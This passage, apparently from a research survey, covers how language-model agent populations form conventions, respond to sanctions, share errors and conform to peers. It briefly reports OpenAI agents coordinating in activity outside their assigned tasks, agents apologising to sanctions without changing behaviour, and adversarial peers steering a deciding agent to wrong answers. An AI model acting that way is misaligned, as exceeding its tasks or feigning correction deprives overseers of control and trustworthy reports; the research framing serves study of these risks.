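Running every choice through a language model is too slow for large groups. A run with 10,000 agents and 100 rounds requires 2 million choices. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using the fact that an agent with two words and a memory of five interactions has only 1,365 possible memories. Each remembered interaction has four possible outcomes, and an agent can remember zero to five interactions, so the total is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024.

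The researchers gave the model each of these memories once and read off the scores, called logits, that it assigned to the two words. They converted the scores into probabilities with

P(word 1) = exp(w₁/T) / [exp(w₁/T) + exp(w₂/T)]

where w₁ and w₂ are the scores and T is the sampling temperature, here 0.5. If word 1 scores one point higher, its probability is 88%. The simulated agents then look up their probabilities in a table and draw a word at random. In small groups, the results closely matched those from running the models directly.

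The team applied this to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. They used eleven word pairs from a benchmark of social stereotypes, such as "man" and "woman". Interaction changed the models' initial preferences in three ways:

- It amplified some. Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups settled on it more often than individuals chose it.
- It created others. GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
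- It reversed a few. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

These preferences are for labels in a game, not opinions about people. They also differed between models. For "her" and "his", agents of all four models started with nearly the same preference, but Phi-4 and QwQ groups settled on "her", while groups of the other two models settled on "his".

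Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o, groups settled on "African" 59.9% of the time with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100, and 100% with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

Chance matters less in a large group. Suppose each agent's first choice is M with probability 52%. In about a third of groups of 24, fewer than half the agents will start with M, and Q may win. In a group of 10,000, this happens about three times in 100,000. A test on a few dozen agents can therefore suggest that either convention may emerge, even though a large deployment of the same model would almost always settle on M.

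For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. Let xₖ be the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term counts agents leaving memory k, and the second counts agents arriving at it. Agreement on either word is an equilibrium of this equation. In most cases, agreement on the favoured word is stable, while agreement on the other is either unstable or stable but hard to reach from a mixed start. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither equilibrium is stable, so large groups never agree.

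### When memory helps

The experiments so far fixed the memory at five interactions. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) varied this number in groups of ten agents choosing among ten invented labels. The table shows how many of nine groups were in full agreement after 200 rounds.

| Model | No memory | 3 interactions | 10 interactions |
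|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen is the exception. All its groups with memory reached full agreement at some point, but most then lost it. This model gives great weight to the latest interaction. When two older records showed one label and the latest showed another, it favoured the latest label 91.6% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the 32-billion-parameter version. One mismatch can therefore make an agent abandon a convention. This can't fully explain why groups lost agreement, because they recovered whenever the experimenters planted a single conflicting record.

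An agent's readiness to accept a new name also matters. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses an older version of the game, in which each agent keeps a list of names. A speaker proposes a name from its list. If the listener's list already contains that name, both agents delete all their other names. Otherwise, the listener adds it. In the paper's version, a language model plays the listener and answers yes or no, and a yes triggers the deletion.

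At the lowest temperature, Microsoft's Phi-3 14B answered yes to only about three quarters of the names already on its list. Its agents accumulated about 34 names each and had not agreed after 175,000 interactions. This may be partly due to the wording of the prompt. The question was "Do we add w to the list?", where w was the proposed name, and "no" is a sensible answer if the name is already there.

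### When groups split

In most of these games any two agents could meet, but real agents often deal with only a few others. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks. Each agent had three neighbours and chose among ten letters. Four of the networks had short paths between any two agents, and the other four had tight clusters or longer paths.

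| Network | Memory | Final match rate | Interactions until settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Short paths | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Clustered | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Clustered | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

A network counted as settled once the number of letters in use stopped falling, even if more than one remained. With a memory of ten, the clustered networks settled quickly because each cluster agreed on its own letter, and these differences between clusters persisted. The agents that linked clusters did worst because their neighbours used different letters.

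On networks with short paths, a long memory slowed the agents down by preserving outdated evidence. An agent that remembers the last ten uses, all of them Q, must see six uses of M before M outnumbers Q, while an agent that remembers only the last two must see two. The agents' choices fitted fictitious play, the counting rule described earlier, better than a rule based on which letters had earned them the most points.

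A program can also split a group by how it pairs the agents. Saab and Abdallah ran groups of four different models in which the program paired agents with similar preferences. Every agent played in every round, yet none of the 27 groups ever agreed. When the program instead connected agents from different camps, 14 of 18 groups with memory ended in agreement.

Contact between agents did not always lead them to agree on a label. Groups that combined Yi with other models usually ended with eight agents using one label and two using another, divided by model family. When Yi agents saw another family use a label, they adopted it no more than 3% of the time. Yet groups of only Yi agents nearly always agreed, so testing each model only with copies of itself would not have revealed the problem.

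### Networks of up to 100,000 agents

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the probability tables from the four models in the group-size study to simulate agents on much larger networks. Agreement took up to 12 times as long when each agent had only four contacts. With 16 contacts, QwQ groups took at most 1.8 times as long as groups in which any two agents could meet.

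Sparse networks sometimes helped groups agree. Large Llama groups never agreed on "young" or "old" when any two agents could meet, but always did when each agent had four fixed contacts. Agreement failed again when the program reshuffled those contacts before every interaction, so it depended on agents keeping the same contacts. The network affected which word the group chose in only 2 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement.

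Position mattered much more for committed agents. On the most uneven network, a few hubs had dozens of contacts, while about half the agents had only four or five. The median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when the researchers placed them at random, and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. A hub takes part in about 12 times as many interactions as a poorly connected agent, so its choices enter many more agents' memories.

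A test in which any agent can meet any other may therefore make a convention seem harder to overturn than it is. For Phi-4's favoured words, the median critical mass fell from 28.8% in such groups to 12.8% when each agent had four contacts, even with random placement. For Llama, it rose from 23.7% to 30.7%.

### What a convention is evidence of

A settled convention is very good evidence of what other agents will do. A newcomer that copies what it sees in two or three interactions will match almost every partner. But it learns only about the agents it deals with. In the clustered networks, an agent could match its neighbours nine times out of ten while other clusters used different letters.

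The existence of a convention is not evidence that the chosen option is best. Lewis describes two people who can meet in any of three places. Meeting at the first is worth 1.5 to each of them, at the second 1.2 and at the third 1. If they are used to the third place, neither gains by changing alone, because a person who waits at the first place without the other gets only 0.5. They may keep meeting at the third place indefinitely, even if both know it is the worst.

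Groups can also agree on a wrong answer. Saab and Abdallah replaced the labels with the answers to 100 multiple-choice questions, chosen because the model was especially unsure about them. Six copies of Qwen2.5 7B saw each other's choices, without explanations, over 20 rounds. When the program paired them at random, 13.8% of groups agreed on the right answer and 27.8% on the same wrong one. Unanimous groups were therefore right about 33% of the time, no more often than the average agent (34%). Unanimity was a better sign of correctness on an easier set of questions, where unanimous groups were right about 92% of the time and the average agent 87.5%.

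### From names to richer work

The naming game leaves out much of what agents do at work. A team of coding agents might settle on a file layout in a similar way, since almost any consistent layout will do. But some layouts are better than others, changing one later takes a lot of work, and no program awards the agents 100 points for making the same choice.

That last difference is the main objection in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026). The experimenters gave the agents a reason to agree by rewarding matches, so the results show that language models can sustain a convention under such a reward, but not which conventions they would form without it. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" that also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent. Its instructions don't assign a score to either aim. They also point out that above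 the critical group size the outcome is no longer arbitrary. Each agent still has Lewis's reason to use the favoured word, which is that others use it, but the group's history no longer determines which word is favoured.

The models may also recognise the game. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) suggests that they could be reproducing a result from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original team, responds that genuinely emergent dynamics can still be studied in such groups. Recognition could explain why agents try to match, but it doesn't easily explain which name they settle on, because knowing the game gives no reason to prefer M to Q. The collective bias also appeared with reworded prompts and with random strings in place of letters.

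Agents doing real work can usually talk to each other, so they could propose a convention directly. Flint and colleagues tested a limited form of this by letting agents add a short reason for each choice. Biases still appeared and grew stronger in larger groups, although the team has not yet tested whether reversals occur. The models in these studies are much less capable than the best current ones, and most groups contained copies of a single model. To study newer agents in real work, Anagnou and Salge suggest replaying the logs of deployed systems with some of the channels between agents cut. If a shared behaviour disappears, the agents were maintaining it through those channels.

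## Approval, punishment and the learning of norms

A driver who strays to the wrong side of the road meets oncoming traffic, so that convention largely enforces itself. Many other useful patterns do not, because an agent gains by breaking them. In a common version of the public goods game described earlier, four players get 20 tokens each in every round and choose how many to put into a shared pot, and each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player. If everyone gives everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens. A player who free-rides, keeping all 20 while the others give theirs, ends with 44 tokens, 12 more than if everyone had given, while each of the others ends with 24, which is 8 fewer.

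An agent sanctions another when it rewards or punishes the other's behaviour. Suppose players can assign punishment points after each round, and each point takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. Five points take 15 tokens from the free rider, so keeping the 20 is no longer profitable. The harm to the others did not reduce the free rider's own payoff, but the fine does so immediately. Sanctions can change the behaviour of an agent that stays in the population, whereas markets, as described earlier, can change a population by replacing its agents.

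Punishment has its own free-rider problem. If the punished player gives everything in the next round, each of the others gains 8 tokens, but a player who paid for all five punishment points comes out only 3 ahead. Each player would therefore rather leave the punishing to someone else. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), an experiment with language models, calls this a second-order dilemma.

### Learning what the group punishes

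One solution is to give agents a separate reason to punish. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, did this with reinforcement learners in a Markov game that also had a public record of sanctions. Their design, the Classifier Norm Model, works as follows:

1. Record. Whenever one agent is close enough to punish another, the program notes what the potential punisher saw and whether it punished. Holding back counts as approval. Every agent can read the whole record.
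2. Predict. Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability that the group would punish.
3. Punish. An agent that punishes earns a small bonus if its classifier put that probability at one half or more. Otherwise it loses twice as much. Holding back earns and costs nothing.
4. Comply. The agent also learns from the game's ordinary rewards, which fall when others punish it, so it learns to avoid what they punish.

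The punishment is a beam that freezes its target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards removes the target for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

The agents never see each other's rewards or policies, so this approach could suit agents that belong to different companies. For example, a driver can honk at a self-driving car without knowing what the car is trying to maximise.

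### Two tasks that need agreement

In the first task, 16 agents live among red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green. Planting takes time away from eating, so the agents have to share the work as well as agree on a colour. In the second task, apples grow only if the agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other.

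In both games, an agent takes on the colour of its latest work and turns grey when it eats, which makes free riders easy to spot.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry task 20 times and the pollution task 10 times. Groups with the classifier were better than ordinary learners at settling on one colour or one kind of pollution, and they earned more in total, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry task and rose in the pollution task, but the targets changed. Agents that planted the most common colour were less likely to be hit than free riders or agents that planted the second most common one.

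### How a chance pattern becomes a rule

The classifier can turn a slight early tendency into a firm rule. Suppose agents have equally many opportunities to punish grey agents and red ones, and by chance they punish grey agents 6% of the time and red ones 3%. Grey agents then receive two thirds of all punishments but only 49% of the approvals. Training gives punishments and approvals equal total weight, so the classifier's output is about 58% for a grey agent and 40% for a red one. Agents now get a bonus for punishing grey agents and a loss for punishing red ones, although the group left both alone more than nine times out of ten.

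The same process works whether or not the pattern is good. If agents happen to plant blue berries early on and punish those who don't, the group can settle on blue, which no agent prefers, as happened in several runs. Other agents would then punish an agent that switched to red, even though half the group likes red best.

Anagnou and Salge cite a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. This norm helped sellers at buyers' expense. The algorithms settled on different prices across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

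Vinitsky and colleagues changed three parts of the model in the pollution task, with ten runs for each change:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The classifier keeps learning instead of stopping after 50 million steps | Total reward rises sharply, then falls quickly |
| Each agent learns only from the sanctions it sees itself | Better than ordinary learners, but worse than with a public record |
| The bonus and the loss are equal, and smaller than the reward for an apple | Slightly lower reward, still better than ordinary learners |

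They suggest two explanations for the first result. Agents may keep hitting cooperators by accident after free-riding has declined, which trains the classifier to predict punishment for cooperation. Or the classifier may forget how the group treats a forbidden act once nobody commits it, much as the self-playing chess program forgot how to punish a reckless opening. Stopping the classifier's training avoids both problems, but the bonus keeps rewarding the old pattern even if the group would be better off with a new one.

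The experiment does not show why agents would want to punish with the group, since the designers built in that motivation. It also relies on visible colours, so an agent that could free-ride without changing colour would be much harder to sanction.

### A taboo against poisonous berries

Sanctions can also serve as feedback when a harm arrives too late for an agent to trace its cause. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), eight agents at a time gather 24 kinds of berry, one of them poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 steps after an agent eats the berry, and by then the agent has usually eaten many others. The discount factor is 0.99, so a loss 100 steps away also counts for only 37% of the same loss now.

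| Event | Agent that acts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Eats any berry | +4 | |
| Eats a poisonous berry | +4, but later berries bring only 1 once the poison takes effect | |
| Punishes an agent with no mark | −20 | −35 |
| Punishes an agent with a mark | +15 | −35 |

The experiment compared groups with no rules, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with a second taboo on a harmless one. An agent that eats a taboo berry gets a mark that only the others can see. Eating the berry still brings 4 points, but the expected loss from punishment is larger than this gain if the chance of being punished is above about 11%. The agent can therefore learn to avoid the berry without learning that it is poisonous.

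The groups learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when it was taboo, and they learned in stages. They first stopped punishing agents at random, then became better at catching marked agents, and finally began to avoid the taboo berries. Until the agents can punish reliably, breaking the rule brings no consistent penalty for them to learn from.

### What a pointless taboo adds

The second taboo forbade a harmless berry, and the group lost 20 points each time an agent punished another for eating it. Throughout training, the taboo nevertheless reduced the time agents spent poisoned. Early on, agents with two taboos broke them more often, simply because there were more forbidden berries. Later they ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with only one taboo.

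Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. Catching a marked agent takes the same skills whichever berry it ate, so a second taboo gives agents more chances to learn them. Accuracy also matters, because a mistaken punishment lowers the group's score by 55 points. Some groups with one taboo went back to punishing unmarked agents, while groups with two did not.

The gain in total reward was temporary, and was clearly significant only in the third and fourth of ten training periods. After that, the reward lost by enforcing a useless rule probably offset the rule's benefits. The extra taboo tended to help more when there were more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though the pattern was uneven.

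The environment gave these agents 15 points for each correct punishment, so they did not have to solve the second-order dilemma. It also supplied the rules, so the result concerns how agents learn to enforce and obey existing rules, not how a group develops them.

### Harmless rules as a test of enforcement

Agents may also learn from the enforcement of a pointless rule. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule "silly" if obeying it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, whatever it may mean to the people who follow it. In their example, Awá men in Brazil use only dark feathers on their arrows, except for one man, whom others mock for using bright ones. The colour may make no difference to the hunt, but the mockery shows that the group still enforces its rules.

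In their model, a potential offender obeys a rule only if a bystander is willing to punish. Under an important rule, the potential victim gains 1 point if the offender obeys and loses 1 otherwise, so belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members are willing to punish. Members don't know the true share of willing punishers, and those who lose confidence leave for good.

Suppose 60% of a group's members are punishers, and a new member's starting belief is equivalent to having seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. If the first bystander is not a punisher, which happens 40% of the time, the new member's estimate of the share of punishers drops from 60% to 40%. Now suppose nine harmless rules come up for every important one. After ten bystanders, the estimate is below one half only 17% of the time, and nine of those ten encounters carried no risk of loss.

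The simulations used groups of 100 members. In some, the group had enough punishers, but its members had become unsure whether the rules would be enforced. When signalling a willingness to punish required little of members, about 75% of such groups with nine harmless rules for every important one survived the whole test, while those with few harmless rules lost most of their members. When the share of punishers had actually fallen to 40%, groups with many harmless rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

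The benefit of harmless rules depends on how many points members lose by signalling and how uncertain they are about enforcement. When 60% of members are punishers, an important interaction is worth 0.1 points on average, because a member is the possible victim only half the time. If a punisher loses 0.02 points each time it signals, it loses 0.2 over ten interactions, which is more than an important interaction is worth, so it does better to leave. When members already knew how well enforcement worked, harmless rules only lost them points.

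Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider the effect of adding machines to such a group. For example, if self-driving cars ignored harmless customs of the road, people might have fewer chances to see whether others still enforce important rules.

### Do language models respond as people do?

People usually respond strongly to sanctions. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites experiments in which peer punishment sustained cooperation, and others in which people chose to move to groups that allowed it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on the public goods game described above, with the same costs of punishment. Games lasted ten rounds, and players could not see who had punished them.

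The table shows average contributions in the final round. The last column shows how the punishment an agent received changed with each extra token it contributed. A positive number means more generous agents received more punishment.

| Player | Without punishment | With punishment | Change | Punishment per extra token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
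| Qwen 2.5 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 | |

Punishment raised people's contributions by about 12 tokens and slightly lowered every model's. Three of the models mainly punished the agents that contributed the most. Some people do this too, often to get back at cooperators who punished them. Among the models, however, the punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment it gave in the next.

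Misdirected punishment cannot fully explain the lower contributions. The 3-billion-parameter model's contributions dropped the most, but it showed no tendency to punish either kind of agent. The largest model punished low contributors but still gave slightly less. Replacing the word "punishment" with "fee", "deduction" or "points" had no consistent effect on contributions, though it did change which agents were punished. The program also counted unreadable answers as no punishment, so actual punishment may have been higher. The results come from a working draft on one family of older, fairly small models.

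### A fixed depth of reasoning

Teo argues that these models' depth of reasoning depends on the kind of game and does not change as the game unfolds. Part of the evidence comes from a guessing game in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is the one closest to two thirds of the average. A player who expects an average of 50 should pick 33.3, a player who expects others to pick 33.3 should pick 22.2, and so on. People's guesses are spread over several such depths, with an average of 36.7. Each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers, and the largest model answered 44.44 almost every time.

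In the public goods game without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while average contributions rose slightly for models of every size. Yet when Teo told the largest model what the other players would give, it adjusted its own contribution about as much as people do. It also gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt described a game with no fixed end, but it hardly ever gave less in a round that the prompt identified as the last.

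The lack of a decline is weak evidence that the models don't learn during the game. If every agent gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the average of what the others gave, a group that starts at 10 will stay at 10, even though each agent responds to the others in every round. The unchanged behaviour in the last round is better evidence, but not every newer model shows it. Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the final round of Affonso's games.

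An agent with a fixed depth of reasoning doesn't revise its play, so it learns nothing from a fine. This could explain why punishment failed to raise contributions, but not why contributions fell.

A model that reasons better may cooperate less. In the game used in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents choose each round between a group that allows rewards and punishments and one that does not. Anagnou and Salge report that OpenAI's o1 series and other reasoning models cooperated far less than some ordinary models. A model that calculates the payoffs for a single round will find that giving and punishing both cost it tokens.

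### Rules, votes and reputations

Some groups of language models have sustained cooperation better with shared rules than without them. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents shared a fishery without being told how their actions affected their long-term results. They could see how well others had done, punish each other at some loss to themselves, and vote on a rule in ordinary language. Each run ended when the fish ran out, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed.

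Groups that could neither learn from successful peers nor vote lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups that could only learn from peers lasted 17.6 rounds, and groups that could only vote lasted 27.1. Among agents that started with selfish instructions, groups with only the vote lasted 38.2 rounds. Copying a successful peer can be harmful in a fishery, because the agent that looks most successful in the short run may be overfishing. Voting helped GPT-4o much less than the other models. With voting alone, its groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the others.

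The comparison did not show whether punishment helped. Gupta and colleagues found that cooperation collapsed faster after they switched punishment off, but they tested this with simple rule-based programs. Restrained norms sometimes harmed the group. When fish were plentiful, some groups that started with altruistic instructions caught too little and starved.

A binding rule works even if offenders don't learn from punishment. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents write laws for a fishery as short computer programs. The game tests each law, puts it to a majority vote and then applies it automatically in every later round. For instance, a law that caps the catch makes overfishing impossible instead of just penalising it.

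Rehm ran 40 games per condition across eight models. When the lake could feed everyone, 52.5% of groups without laws and 75.0% of groups with them lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. The difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. When the lake could feed only four of a group's five members, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

When resources were scarce, the agents often proposed laws to expel a member but rarely passed them. In a separate test of one such law, voters approved it 8% of the time when the ballot named an agent who would leave at once, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in some later crisis. The voters evidently gave less weight to a delayed harm, even though they were voting on it directly. A shared reserve of 100 fish reduced the need for expulsion laws, and the share of groups that avoided starvation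 rose to 27.5%.

Reputation can also make cooperation worthwhile, as in the donor game described earlier. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, includes a test of reputation. It covers the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a sum and the one who names less earns a bonus. In the reputation condition, agents meet new co-players each round and see those co-players' past interactions.

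### Sanctions that change nothing

A sanction can change an agent's behaviour only if it affects something the agent acts to protect. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found no effect of sanctions on behaviour in a simulated town of agents running on xAI's Grok. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next offence was one hour of game time. However, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and its prompt told it to create conflict. In its written reasoning, the agent treated complaints as more conflict rather than something to avoid. The researchers had also designed the rule-enforcement system they tested, so independent experiments with other models and less hostile prompts would provide better evidence.

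Anagnou and Salge warn that a language model may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to improve without changing what it does, so its words are not a reliable measure of whether the sanction has worked. They recommend making the sanction harsher and checking whether the agent's actions change as well as its words. If only the apology changes, the sanction has not affected anything the agent acts to protect.

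Groups can also punish the agents that enforce a rule. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) in which agents could punish both cheats and those who failed to punish cheats. When prompts made the agents very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents punished those who had punished it. Peers can also encourage prohibited conduct more directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how OpenAI agents organised one another and joined in activity they recognised as outside their assigned tasks.

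## Other agents' opinions as a check on an answer

An agent that is unsure of an answer can ask other agents for theirs. In many systems, several copies of a model answer the same question, and the program either takes the most common answer or lets the copies discuss their answers first. These agents can all answer before seeing each other's answers, and they can give reasons, whereas the buyers in the queue described earlier chose one after another and saw only each other's choices.

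### When agreement is evidence

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

so the majority is right about 84% of the time. When all five agree, they are right 98.6% of the time. If the agents share every error, however, the majority is right only 70% of the time. They then agree on every question, so their agreement is no evidence at all.

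Most groups fall between these extremes. A useful measure is the effective number of opinions,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. It gives the number of independent agents whose average estimate would be equally accurate. Ten agents with ρ = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case. The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates with equally large errors, and a rough guide for votes.

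### How often language models share errors

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.771. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, and any number of such models would count as at most 1.3. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, so three people count as 1.9 to 2.5. Leaving out questions whose outcomes might have been in the models' training data made little difference.

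Using more capable models may not make their agreement a better check on an answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and found that the rate was higher for more accurate models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of such cases, although neither company has disclosed a connection between the two models.

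In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote can't identify which one. Shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, because a vote also gives weak models as much weight as the best one.

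### Three reasons an agent changes its answer

An agent that changes its answer during a discussion might have changed it even without the other agents' influence. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the possible causes in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, the researchers asked each copy to answer again in three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasons.

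This gave 5,200 cases. The table counts each case once, under the first condition that changed the answer. The last two rows include only changes to an answer that another copy had given.

| What changed the answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing others' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Reading their reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

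Only the second and third rows can show conformity, meaning a change towards other agents' answers because those agents hold them. Of the copies that changed their answer after seeing others' answers, 55% also changed it when they reconsidered alone, though not always to the same answer. Without that comparison, all of the changes would have seemed to be caused by the other agents.

Models vary widely in how often they change their answers without input from other agents. On the same benchmark, the rate was 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. The rate also depends on how the request is worded. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked simply to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

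### Misleading and correcting

A group is a useful check only if it corrects more errors than it causes. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested both effects with four open models on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets. Each model answered alone, then saw answers from six invented peers, without reasons, and answered again. In one condition all six peers gave the right answer, and in another all six gave the same wrong answer. In the mixed condition, three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

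| Model | Right answers abandoned, mixed peers | Right answers abandoned, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

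Unanimously wrong peers raised the rate of harmful changes by 47 percentage points compared with mixed peers, while unanimously right peers raised the rate of corrections by only 19. Qu and colleagues suggest this is because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and because a bare answer may create doubt without showing how to solve the problem.

The choice of baseline also contributes. The mixed peers already gave the right answer three votes, so making them all right added only three more. Making them all wrong took away those three votes and gave at least five more to a single wrong answer. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer together than the two increases are, and Qwen followed right peers slightly more often than wrong ones.

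Models' errors also became more alike when their peers all gave the same wrong answer. A model whose first answer was already wrong switched to the peers' answer 56.8% of the time. Agreement after such an exchange is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement before it.

Job titles had a smaller effect. Giving one of the mixed peers a title such as "team leader" raised harmful changes from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered corrections from 32.7% to 30.4%. Models also followed titled peers more often as the number of titled peers rose from one to five, whether those peers were right or wrong. But all the titled peers gave the same answer and all the others gave the opposing one, so this increase may reflect the number of votes rather than the titles.

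Asking the models to think more did not help them tell good advice from bad. When all peers were wrong, step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also reduced corrections. A final request to reflect reduced harmful changes to 41.2%, but when all peers were right, it also reduced corrections from 52.7% to 33.4%.

GPT-4o did better with real peers. Hao and colleagues compared copies whose first answer was right with copies whose first answer was wrong but that had at least one correct peer, adjusting for how many peers shared the copy's first answer. After seeing the others' answers, the wrong copies switched to a correct one 33.1% of the time, while the right copies switched to a wrong one 24.4% of the time. A lack of correct peers was the greater difficulty. Among copies that were wrong and did not change their answer on their own, 49.2% had no correct peer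 and only 11.3% had a majority of correct peers.

### What makes a wrong answer persuasive

In many systems, one agent collects other agents' opinions and makes the final decision. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent five peers and told some of them to argue for the same wrong answer. The peers ran on the same model as the deciding agent. The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy on economics and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro.

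| Model | No adversaries | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 73.5% | 66.0% | 41.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.0% | 63.5% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.5% | 65.5% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 57.0% | 36.0% | 0.5% |

Two adversaries did little harm, but three, which formed a majority, did much more. The same was true for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Its accuracy on questions about race that the text gave too little information to answer was 98.6% with two adversaries and 66.8% with three.

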